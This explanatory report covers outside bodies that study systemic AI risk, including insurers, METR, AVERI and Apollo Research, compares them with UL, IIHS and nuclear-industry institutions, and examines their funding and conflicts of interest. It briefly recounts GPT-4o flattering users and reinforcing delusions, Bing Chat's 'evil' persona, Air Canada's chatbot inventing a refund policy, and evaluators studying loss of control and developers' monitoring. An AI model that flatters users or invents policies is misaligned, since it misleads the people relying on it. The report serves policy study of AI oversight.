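# Independent institutions that measure systemic AI risk and publish guidance on reducing it

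## What systemic AI risk is and who studies it from outside

Systemic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on a large scale, through one severe event or through linked failures that spread. Most firms that use AI do not train their own models. They pay a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model and use it to build products such as customer-service chatbots or AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with software tools under limited human supervision. Suppose one of those providers releases an update with a flaw that makes the model approve refunds it should refuse. Every product that calls the model picks up the flaw at about the same time, and thousands of firms that have never dealt with each other lose money for the same reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments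 that depend on just three providers at over 80%.

A handful of organizations outside AI developers and governments study this kind of harm and publish advice on reducing it. Most are nonprofits that test models, grade companies or collect data, and at least one is a business that sells insurance.

The 80% figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 US decision-makers by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Respondents reported how much of their AI work ran on each model, and the surveyors weighted the answers by the scale of each application. Anthropic had 40% of usage, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. These shares are roughly equivalent to shares of spending, but they are a poor measure of how many separate deployments would fail if one provider failed. They also cover far more than agents,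 since only 16% of enterprise deployments met the survey's definition of a true agent.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, got a different ranking in its survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which gives OpenAI about 56% of spending. *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, published by The Decoder, reports that the 100 executives in that survey expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which adds up to 89%. Each investor's survey puts its own company first, but the two agree almost exactly on how concentrated spending is among the three providers, which makes that finding easier to believe than either ranking. Trout and colleagues list the share of deployed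 *agents* that relies on these providers among the numbers that nobody systematically tracks.

### Three uses of "systemic risk"

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model. The tie to capabilities narrows the definition. A power failure in a data centre that stopped a million agents would do wide damage, but it would probably fall outside Article 3(65) because the cause is unrelated to what the model can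 do.

Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces many losses at once. If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, its expected loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total in a typical year will be within about $10 million of that. If the policies instead all depend on one model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and triggering every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need far more capital to survive that year, though its average loss is the same. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly for AI, and that it resembles the risk of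 terrorism or a pandemic more than the risks covered by ordinary accident insurance.

Evaluators, who test what AI systems can do or tend to do, mostly study different harms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Other evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. One model at one company could be enough to cause any of these harms, even if the damage didn't spread through a market.

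Insurers call a loss catastrophic if it reaches at least hundreds of millions of dollars, while people in AI policy usually reserve the word for what Trout and colleagues call societal-scale risk, with losses above roughly $50 billion. For comparison, Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world, and about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

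### How one fault becomes many losses

A **single point of failure** is a component whose failure disables everything that depends on it. Model providers are obvious candidates. In 2025 OpenAI changed its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Many application developers keep a backup model from another provider, which helps when the main model stops responding. It helps much less with a fault like GPT-4o's, because a subtly wrong model keeps answering and nothing triggers the switch to the backup.

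A **correlated loss** occurs when the same outside event harms many independent firms, even if they share no supplier. Trout and colleagues give the example of an appeal court ruling that widens the liability of companies that deploy AI, which immediately makes every such company a worse risk, whichever model it uses.

Models from different providers may also make the same mistakes, in which case buying from several providers gives less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models agree with each other more than with the right answer, and simulates a labour market in which firms screen résumés with the same model or with different ones. But the measured overlap depends on which models and questions researchers include and how much agreement they would expect from independent models, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows.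 Two good models will agree on most easy questions without sharing any defect, so an insurer that counts this agreement as correlated error will overstate its exposure.

A failure can also **emerge from interaction**, even when no component is broken and there is no common trigger. Early in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an "evil" character and posted the results on social media. The chatbot found those posts when it searched the web during later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out and gave users more to post. Nobody designed this loop, and a pre-release test of the chatbot alone could not have included the posts because they did not exist yet. Trout and colleagues use "systemic risk" only for failures of this type, a narrower meaning than either the everyday one or the EU's.

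### Evaluation, audit, standard and loss control

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. The case is small but useful for distinguishing four kinds of work.

An *evaluation* is a structured test, such as putting several hundred questions about refunds to the chatbot and counting the invented answers. An *audit* is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that may not be public. If the airline claims that a filter blocks answers not based on its real policies, the auditor looks at the filter, its logs and the staff who maintain it. A *standard* is a written set of requirements specific enough for an auditor to check, such as a rule that the filter must exist and the chatbot must pass a given test every quarter. Looser documents that offer principles for a company's internal use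 are usually called frameworks, but Trout and colleagues concede that the line between the two is very blurry. *Loss control* is the insurers' term for practical measures that make losses rarer or smaller, and for advice on taking them. Examples include showing customers a link to the real policy or having a person approve any refund above $200.

### Why outsiders do the measuring

A model's developer is best placed to examine it because the developer holds the training data, internal test results and usage logs, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies should not "check their own homework" on safety and security, whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. A customer has a sounder motive because it bears the loss if the system fails, but it sees only its own use of the system. Many customers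 are also not ready for the task. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

An independent assessor is neither the maker of a system nor its customer, so it can compare several companies and publish what it finds. Its weakness is that it needs those companies to give it access. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for model access and free tokens (the units of text by which developers meter use). Independence also doesn't guarantee quality. Trout and colleagues cite some estimates that the United Kingdom alone has more than 500 firms selling AI assurance, and that few if any are certified by the national accreditation service.

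Risks that many firms share would also tend to get too little study even if every developer were perfectly honest, because knowledge about them is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they paid for it. Suppose 1,000 firms rely on one model, each would lose $1 million if it failed, and a $5 million study would lead to fixes that cut the chance of failure by two percentage points. Each firm's expected saving is $20,000, so no firm will commission the study, although together they would save $20 million. The developer might commission it to protect its reputation, but its contracts often cap what it owes to customers, and CSIS notes that these caps shift the remaining risk to the firms that deploy the model. The developer also has little reason to study how its agents behave among its rivals' agents.

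The same pattern applies to the choice of model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reviews work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If every employer uses the best available résumé screener, an applicant it wrongly rejects is turned down by all of them.

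 *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) goes on to ask how far a learning method can reduce such joint errors while each model stays accurate.

Insurers are a partial exception to this logic. An insurer that covered 300 of the 1,000 firms would save $6 million from the study and could pay for it alone. Trout and colleagues give the example of a fire-resistant roof, which also protects the neighbours' houses, so an insurer that covers much of the street benefits from that added protection. They therefore want insurers to found or support a research body for AI, modelled on the institute that US car insurers fund to crash-test cars.

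The argument holds only while insurers carry the risk. An insurer that excludes AI failures from its policies saves nothing when they become rarer, and much of the market is moving toward exclusion. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, so an insurer would struggle to tell if 300 of its policyholders shared one. Competing insurers also tend to keep loss data to themselves when they think it gives them an edge in pricing. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures among interacting agents, which is what the public-good argument would predict.

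### The present bodies

Seven organisations illustrate the range of outside work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that aims to make outside audits of the most capable AI systems effective and universal. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded it. AIUC is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

| Body | Form | What it measures | What it publishes |
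|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, with a small paid contract from the European AI Office | What AI agents can do, whether they take actions nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions | Research, assessments of developers, incident investigations |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | How well audits and benchmarks work | Proposals, tools and contributions to standards for audits |
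| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Trends in AI capabilities, computing power and usage | Datasets and benchmark results |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit that also campaigns on AI policy | Safety practices of leading developers | An index that grades each company |
| SaferAI | Nonprofit | Quality of developers' risk management | Company ratings |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | University research project | Types of AI risk, and reported incidents | A repository of risks and an incident tracker |
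| AIUC | Company that sells AI insurance | Security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses deploy | AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with quarterly revisions |

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models for dangerous capabilities, but they are government bodies. Governments can run classified national-security tests that Trout and colleagues believe no private evaluator could reproduce.

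AIUC's place in the table matters when reading *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, as do three more of its 37 authors. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to reward companies that meet robust standards for AI agents, and they compare four such standards, including AIUC-1. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that they judged all four on the same dimensions, using published texts. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the risk-modelling firm Moody's Analytics, all of which could gain from a larger market in AI insurance. Anthropic and OpenAI employ one author each. Four authors list AVERI as an affiliation and a fifth, Bri Treece, advises it; Brundage names AIUC among AVERI's donors. Only Trout takes responsibility for every claim, as the others contributed to or reviewed particular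 sections.

None of this makes the report wrong, but some of its numbers deserve more trust than others. A reader can trace the 80% figure to an outside survey and check it against another. The claim that good insurance would add about $200 billion to US output over a decade is AIUC's own estimate. The company took the International Monetary Fund's forecast of the gains from AI and varied one input, a score for how well prepared the United States is, from 0.71 to 0.79. AIUC itself chose that range to represent the effect of insurance, so the $200 billion follows from its assumption and isn't evidence that the assumption is right.

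## The safety institutions that insurers and industries built before AI

As Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, its fire insurers encouraged owners to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Since then, insurers, industries and one government agency have set up permanent bodies that each study a hazard and publish ways to reduce it. People who want a similar body for AI often cite these bodies, so it matters what each one did and how strong the evidence is that it worked.

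### Electricity and fire

The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 brought many new and unproven electrical installations to Chicago. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected them for risks of shock and fire, and the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Brady, the head of UL Research Institutes, writes in the anniversary article *129 Years* that Merrill opened a small laboratory in the city the next year with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report on 24 March 1894. The trade magazine Electronic Design adds that the laboratory began as an electrical bureau of the fire insurers' national board and that its first test was on a non-combustible insulating material. The laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Trout and colleagues credit property insurers with founding it, while UL's own histories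 give most of the credit to Merrill.

UL tests products such as toasters against written standards, and those that pass may carry the UL mark. No law required compliance with UL's standards, but insurers came to treat the mark as a sign that a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale appliance buyers look for it too. Insurers no longer fund UL, which has since become three separate organisations.

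The sprinkler industry, by contrast, had too many standards. Installers within 100 miles of Boston were using nine of them, so a firm with factories in two nearby towns might have needed two designs. Insurance executives formed the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896 to agree on one standard, and a National Electrical Code followed in 1897, according to NFPA. NFPA and Underwriters Laboratories were close from the start. Merrill was NFPA's secretary-treasurer from 1903 to 1908 and later its president, according to a history posted on Firefighter Nation, an online forum.

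NFPA opened its membership to people outside insurance in 1904. It has often written rules in response to disasters. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones* traces NFPA's Life Safety Code of 1913 to the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, which killed 146 people in 1911. NFPA now publishes more than 300 codes and standards. Committees of engineers, practitioners, officials and industry representatives revise them on a regular cycle, according to *Nfpa*, a profile by the engineering society IEEE.

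NFPA has no power to enforce its codes. According to PEI, a trade association for the petroleum equipment industry, states, cities and national governments copy the codes into law, word for word or with small changes, and many courts treat them as the professional standard even where no law adopts them. UL tests products, NFPA writes codes that require builders to use products certified by an approved tester, and governments make the codes binding.

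### From an arcing wire to the electrical code

The arc-fault circuit interrupter went through all of these stages. An arc fault occurs when current jumps across a gap, for example where a nail has damaged a cable inside a wall. The arc is hot enough to set fire to wood or insulation, but it may draw too little current to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. An arc-fault interrupter monitors the current for the irregular pattern that arcing produces and cuts the power when it detects it.

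UL investigated the technology in the mid-1990s, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a US federal agency, published its final report in September 1995. According to Trout and colleagues, UL introduced standard 1699, which set requirements for the device, in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code required the device's use from the 1999 edition. Getting from the investigation to the code took about four years, and states and cities then had to adopt the new edition.

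Engineers at the commission estimated that these interrupters could prevent at least half of all electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by about 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues present this decline as evidence that the standards save lives, but the figures don't prove that the interrupters caused it.

Electrical codes mostly apply to new wiring, so most older homes would have gone without an interrupter for years. If interrupters prevent half of the electrical fires in homes that have them, more than half of all homes would need one for interrupters alone to explain a 27% fall. Owners were also replacing old wiring and appliances over those 23 years, and fire departments may have changed how they classify the causes of fires. The number of homes grew, so the risk per home fell by more than 27%, which leaves even more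 to explain. Figures for only the first and last years don't show when the fall began. If much of it came before many homes had an interrupter, something else caused that part.

A better test would compare houses built shortly before and shortly after their city adopted the 1999 code. These houses would be similar in age and construction, so a large difference in electrical fires would be hard to explain without the device. Trout and colleagues cite no such comparison. The case is good evidence that a private laboratory's work on a hazard can lead to a legal requirement, but much weaker evidence about how many fires the requirement prevented.

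### Crash tests and wind tunnels

For much of the twentieth century, US officials treated road safety as a matter of how people drove. Academics challenged this view with a series of reports called Automobile Crash Injury Research, which tied injuries to particular features of cars. Carmakers quickly and voluntarily made changes, such as fitting safer door latches. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) describes how three insurance associations took up the academics' approach in 1959 and founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Insurers and insurance associations in the United States and Canada still fund the IIHS, which uses their claims data to help decide which crashes to study.

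In its early tests, IIHS put 1970 and 1971 models from several brands through the same low-speed crashes and found that the newer cars cost markedly more to repair on average. Its president then took the results to a Senate subcommittee. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, IIHS repeated the tests and found that repair costs had risen again. In 1975 it tested the effects of a proposal to weaken the federal bumper standard and found that drivers would lose the savings from the existing standard. Repair bills are easy to understand, but they mainly measure what insurers lose. A car can be cheap to repair and still protect its occupants badly, so these tests covered only the part of safety where insurers and drivers had the same financial interest.

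IIHS later became better known for high-speed crash tests, whose results it publishes as ratings for car buyers. Carmakers redesign their cars to get better ratings. Once most new cars have the improvement, regulators can make it compulsory with little resistance, and IIHS makes its test harder. It has changed its frontal crash test several times because carmakers learned to do well on the old version, added new features, or created unexpected hazards.

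*New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, a second essay by Frazier in The Regulatory Review, gives IIHS partial credit for federal rules on bumpers and on fuel leaks in rear crashes, state laws setting the drinking age at 21, and local bans on turning right at red lights. Frazier wrote both essays to argue for a similar institution for new technologies, and neither estimates what would have happened without IIHS.

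Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in cars from 1995 to 1999, and they attribute much of the fall to design changes that IIHS ratings prompted. The figure comes from a 2018 study by Viano and Parenteau, whose title lists stronger roofs, curtain and side airbags and "other safety improvements". The newer cars had many of these improvements at once, so comparing the two generations can't isolate the effect of the ratings. Comparing cars of the same year, type and weight but with different ratings would be more convincing, though researchers would still have to adjust for the drivers, since cautious people may be more likely to buy highly rated cars.

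Trout and colleagues also say that IIHS contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. IIHS existed for only the last four decades of that century, and better roads, medical care and traffic laws also saved lives, so the figure is weak evidence of how much IIHS contributed.

The property insurers' counterpart is the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS). It demonstrates its construction standard, Fortified, by comparing a Fortified house with a conventionally built one in a wind tunnel. This comparison is better controlled than one between old and new cars, because IBHS chooses both the wind and the construction. But a wind tunnel test can't show how many owners will pay for a stronger house, or how closely builders will follow the standard when nobody inspects their work.

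### Claim files, near misses and peer inspections

Engineers can crash cars on purpose to learn what makes them safer, but anaesthetists can't make fatal mistakes on purpose, so they turned to the records of past ones. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project because malpractice premiums had risen sharply in the 1970s. A closed claim is a malpractice case that has ended, and its file typically contains medical records, expert opinions and the amount paid. The project pools these confidential files, looks for patterns and publishes guidance on safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted these practices.

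Pooling matters most for rare accidents. Suppose an accident happens once in 50,000 operations. An insurer whose doctors perform 100,000 operations a year will see about two cases a year, which could easily look unrelated. Twenty such insurers together will see about forty, and if thirty of them involved the same piece of equipment, the cause is much harder to miss.

Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Anaesthetists' premiums also fell, in dollars and relative to those of other doctors, although the average payment per successful claim rose.

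The share of claims is the weakest of these figures, because it can fall without any patient being safer. If 100 claims include 56 for death or brain damage, and the number of lesser claims then rises from 44 to 119, the share drops to 32% even though just as many patients died or suffered brain damage. The mortality rate avoids this problem because it divides deaths by patients treated. But there was no control group, and anaesthetists were also getting better drugs, monitors and training in those decades. Trout and colleagues say only that people in the field widely regard the project and other insurers' efforts as a major driver of the fall. Comparing hospitals that adopted the project's advice early with similar hospitals that adopted it late would give much stronger evidence.

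Claim files also leave out near misses, because a file exists only if somebody was hurt and sought compensation. In aviation, NASA, the US space agency, collects voluntary reports of near misses from people in the industry through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and keeps reporters' identities private. NASA doesn't license or discipline pilots, so a pilot has less to fear from admitting a mistake to it than to an employer or a regulator. Analysts can then look for recurring hazards in the reports, and airlines, manufacturers and regulators can deal with them before anyone dies.

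ASRS is the only body here that a government agency runs. Trout and colleagues count it among programmes that have been highly effective at improving safety. But its reports can't be used to calculate how dangerous flying is, because the number of reports rises both when there are more near misses and when people become more willing to report them.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, nuclear operators across the United States realised that they carried large uninsured losses on their own plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs accreditation programmes, organises inspections by peers from other plants and pools data on incidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators it insures, backs INPO. Operators that do well on safety pay lower premiums, and all members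 have a direct financial reason to care about a badly run plant because they share its losses. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, also sends engineers to inspect plants.

Serious incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen. Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit, though he also says their work supplements public efforts. Government inspectors were in the same plants over the same years, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the decline was due to insurers.

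### Does the comparison with AI hold?

UL, IIHS and the Closed Claims Project all studied things that changed slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 10 years for cars, 45 for aeroplanes and 50 for nuclear plants, but only about 8 months for AI agents. They also cite measurements in which the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. UL and NFPA took about four years to turn the study of arc faults into a code requirement. If that pace of doubling continued, a standard for AI agents that took as long would come into force when agents could handle tasks about 4,000 times longer than when the study began. Risk may not grow in proportion to task length, but few requirements written for the earlier agents would probably suit the later ones.

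Trout and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents will need to be revised much faster than UL's. They also see an advantage in the short cycle, because a fix can reach most users within months, while safer cars take many years to replace older ones on the road. They are right, but the evidence becomes outdated just as quickly. A lawsuit can take years to settle, and by then the model that caused the harm may no longer be on sale, so an AI version of the Closed Claims Project would often study products that nobody uses any more.

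Testing AI models is also harder than testing cars. IIHS could crash a 1970 car and a 1971 car at the same speed and compare the repair bills. An evaluator can put the same questions to two AI models, but a model may answer differently each time, and its provider can change it after the test. Much of the risk also depends on what the customer connects to the model, such as a payment system. Frazier, who favours copying IIHS, adds that car crashes are immediate, visible and common, and that people understand their causes. Some AI harms might take years to develop, and even experts might not recognise them.

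The most serious objection is that most of these bodies started after a lot of harm had already happened, or grew in response to it. Cars were everywhere before IIHS started, and INPO came after Three Mile Island. The worst AI harms that people worry about, such as an engineered pandemic, have no past cases to study, and a body that waited for enough of them would be far too late.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that this lack is weak evidence of how well insurers will eventually price the risk. His main example is nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers had very few accidents to go on, yet they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an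 incident every four years and one every 200 years. A later study found that only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

Trout and colleagues believe that inspections and engineering staff were part of the reason. An engineer who visits a plant can find a badly maintained valve before it causes an accident, so an insurer can learn about risk without waiting for claims. Trout argues that this should be easier with AI, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply and as often as they like, whereas nobody can melt down a working reactor as a test.

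The nuclear case is good evidence that a risk can be estimated without loss data, but it is a single case and the estimate was rough. If "the right order of magnitude" means within a factor of three either way, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 133 to 1 in 1,200, and the fair premium would be nine times as high at one end as at the other. Engineers also knew what a meltdown was and roughly how one would start, and the plants they inspected stayed much the same for decades. None of this holds for a new AI model. People who favour insurance as a way to govern AI also inferred the link between the inspections and the accurate estimate. Both accounts draw on the same earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout completed that research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it.

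Trout thinks the main difficulty is the speed of change, and that the lack of data is a distraction. He draws on insurance against cyberattacks, a field that also changes quickly. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they have agreed on a few controls that stay useful as attacks change, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also draw on the record of cyber insurance, but they doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that gives firms a reason to be safer.

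The comparison probably works best for ordinary failures of AI products, such as wrong refunds or leaked customer records. These are frequent enough to count, and testers can reproduce many of them, so the methods of UL and the Closed Claims Project could carry over if the work were done much faster. For catastrophes, nuclear power is the closer model. Trout's framework is consistent with this, since he finds that insurers have the most room to reduce harm in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a product's buyers. People who live near a nuclear plant, for example, can't punish its operator by taking their business elsewhere, as buyers of a dangerous toaster can.

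### What the successful bodies had in common

None of these bodies initially depended on a single company for money while judging that company's product. IIHS got its funding from insurers, who lost money when cars crashed. INPO comes closest to an industry judging itself, but its members had to share each other's losses, which gave them a reason to be strict.

These institutions also had evidence that outsiders couldn't ordinarily get, and contributors had a reason to supply it. Anaesthetists got cheaper insurance for acting on findings from the claim files, pilots got confidentiality, and nuclear operators got a say in how their peers ran their plants. Insurer funding alone doesn't produce such openness. Cyber insurers mostly kept their loss data to themselves until 2021, when several large ones formed CyberAcuView to pool it. After some breaches, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators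 from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because a written account of what went wrong might have become evidence of negligence. This lowered the insurer's risk of paying for a lawsuit but left the victim knowing less about how to prevent the next attack.

Most of these bodies published results in a form that non-experts could use, such as a mark on a toaster, a repair bill or a crash rating. This mattered because hardly any of them could compel anyone to act. They relied on others with more leverage, such as insurers that offered discounts, shops that refused to stock unmarked goods and city councils that copied codes into law.

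Finally, these institutions kept revising their work. Carmakers got better at passing each version of the frontal crash test. If IIHS had not changed the test, nearly every car would eventually have earned a good rating, and buyers could not have used the ratings to compare cars.

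## How the institutions are funded and governed

An independent assessor competes for researchers with the companies it studies, and those companies keep raising salaries. Even METR, the best-known evaluator, struggles to hire enough people despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Assessors could get funding from five sources: the assessed company, donors, insurers, a pool that several developers pay into, and governments. A funder's influence over the findings depends on whether it can withdraw funding, choose the assessor or decide what is published.

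| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Who chooses the assessor | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the assessed company | The company | The company | Both sides, under their contract |
| Donations | Each donor | Donors decide which assessors survive, and developers decide which ones get access | The assessor, except for material the developer gave in confidence |
| Insurers' contributions | Each insurer | The research body, under a board that insurers would probably appoint | The research body |
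| Pooled levy | Each developer if the levy is voluntary, none if a law compels it | An intermediary | The intermediary's rules |
| Government grant or contract | The legislature or agency | The agency | The contract, and secrecy law for classified work |

Under all five arrangements, the developer still owns the models, logs and internal documents that the assessor needs. Unless a law or contract requires the developer to provide access, it can end an assessment by refusing it, without cutting anyone's funding.

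### Fees from the assessed company

Credit-rating agencies are the standard cautionary example of this model. They grade bonds by how likely the issuer is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades by subscribing to the agencies' publications, but since the 1970s the issuer has usually paid. An issuer could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that promised the best grade, so strict agencies lost business to lenient ones. Before 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages, and many later collapsed. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis called the three largest agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

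The payment system can't be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which held up much better. One difference was the number of clients. Thousands of companies issue bonds, but a few banks put together most of the mortgage securities and brought new deals every month, so losing one bank cost an agency a lot. Evaluators of the most advanced AI also have few possible clients, perhaps half a dozen, and all of them will have another model to test within months.

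Apollo Research charges outside clients to evaluate AI models. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that it generally asks clients to pay market rates. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Outside those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

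The rule against tying fees to outcomes would have prevented an abuse in the bond market, where rating agencies often earned their full fee only if the issuer used their rating. But an evaluator that is paid the same fee whatever it reports may still expect to lose the client's next contract if its report is harsh.

The rule on outside grants is more unusual. A grant for "general support" may buy an unknown amount of goodwill, whereas a fee pays for a defined piece of work at a price that others can compare with the market. Charging developers, as Apollo does, also scales better than relying on donations. If every large developer needed several assessments a year, donors would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, and evaluators that charged would have to compete with others that worked for free. Apollo presents fees as a temporary arrangement until the field has something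 better.

### Donations

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI, whether it is testing models or reviewing developers' own risk reports, and relies on donors instead. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* for August 2026 reported around $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months.

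A commitment is a promise that may cover several years, so this figure isn't METR's income for half a year. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles it to an "annualized" $142 million, which would be right only if donors promised as much again in the next six months.

Having many donors can protect an organisation from closing when one leaves. METR names more than a dozen, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but its list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much funding METR would lose if its largest donor left. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, which shows that Epoch depends heavily on one donor. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

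METR has tightened its rules on who may donate. It was once open to donations from individual employees of AI developers if, among other conditions, the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under the current rule in METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy donors often put money into a charitable fund and later advise the fund where to send it, which a ban on direct gifts alone would still allow.

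AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits, accepts money that METR would refuse. The Decoder reports that AVERI launched in January 2026 with a fundraising target of $13 million and had already raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Brundage writes that these donors include former employees, that the current ones are not executives, and that no donor supplies a majority of AVERI's funding.

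Brundage has a point about employees. They know what their companies hide, and some of them want outsiders to look. But many are also likely to own shares in the company, and a damaging audit could cost them far more than they donated. Excluding executives removes the people most able to trade donations for access, but the remaining donors may still own shares. The risk is smaller at AVERI than it would be at METR, since AVERI mostly designs audits and doesn't intend to become a large-scale auditor.

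Donors who don't work for an AI developer may still own part of one. The Substack author Kevin Bass raised this concern about METR in September 2026, in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of funders names neither body, but it includes pooled funds, which combine money from many sources, so it can't show whether either body's money reaches METR.

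The amounts are large enough to take the worry seriously. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 fundraising valuation of $965 billion, the upper limit would be worth $7.7 billion. A 1% change in Anthropic's value would then change the value of the stake by $77 million, more than everything METR raised in those six months. A foundation can't spend its gains on personal luxuries, but it can use them to make more grants, which benefits its staff and grantees.

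To show influence and not just a motive, Bass would need evidence that a donor asked for gentler reviews or that METR gave them unprompted. METR staff published accounts of weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's the following October. This is only weak evidence against the idea that METR protects Anthropic, because a reviewer that wanted to please a company could also report faults that were easy to fix. A stronger test would be to have people grade the severity of METR's findings without knowing which company each finding is about.

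### Free access as payment in kind

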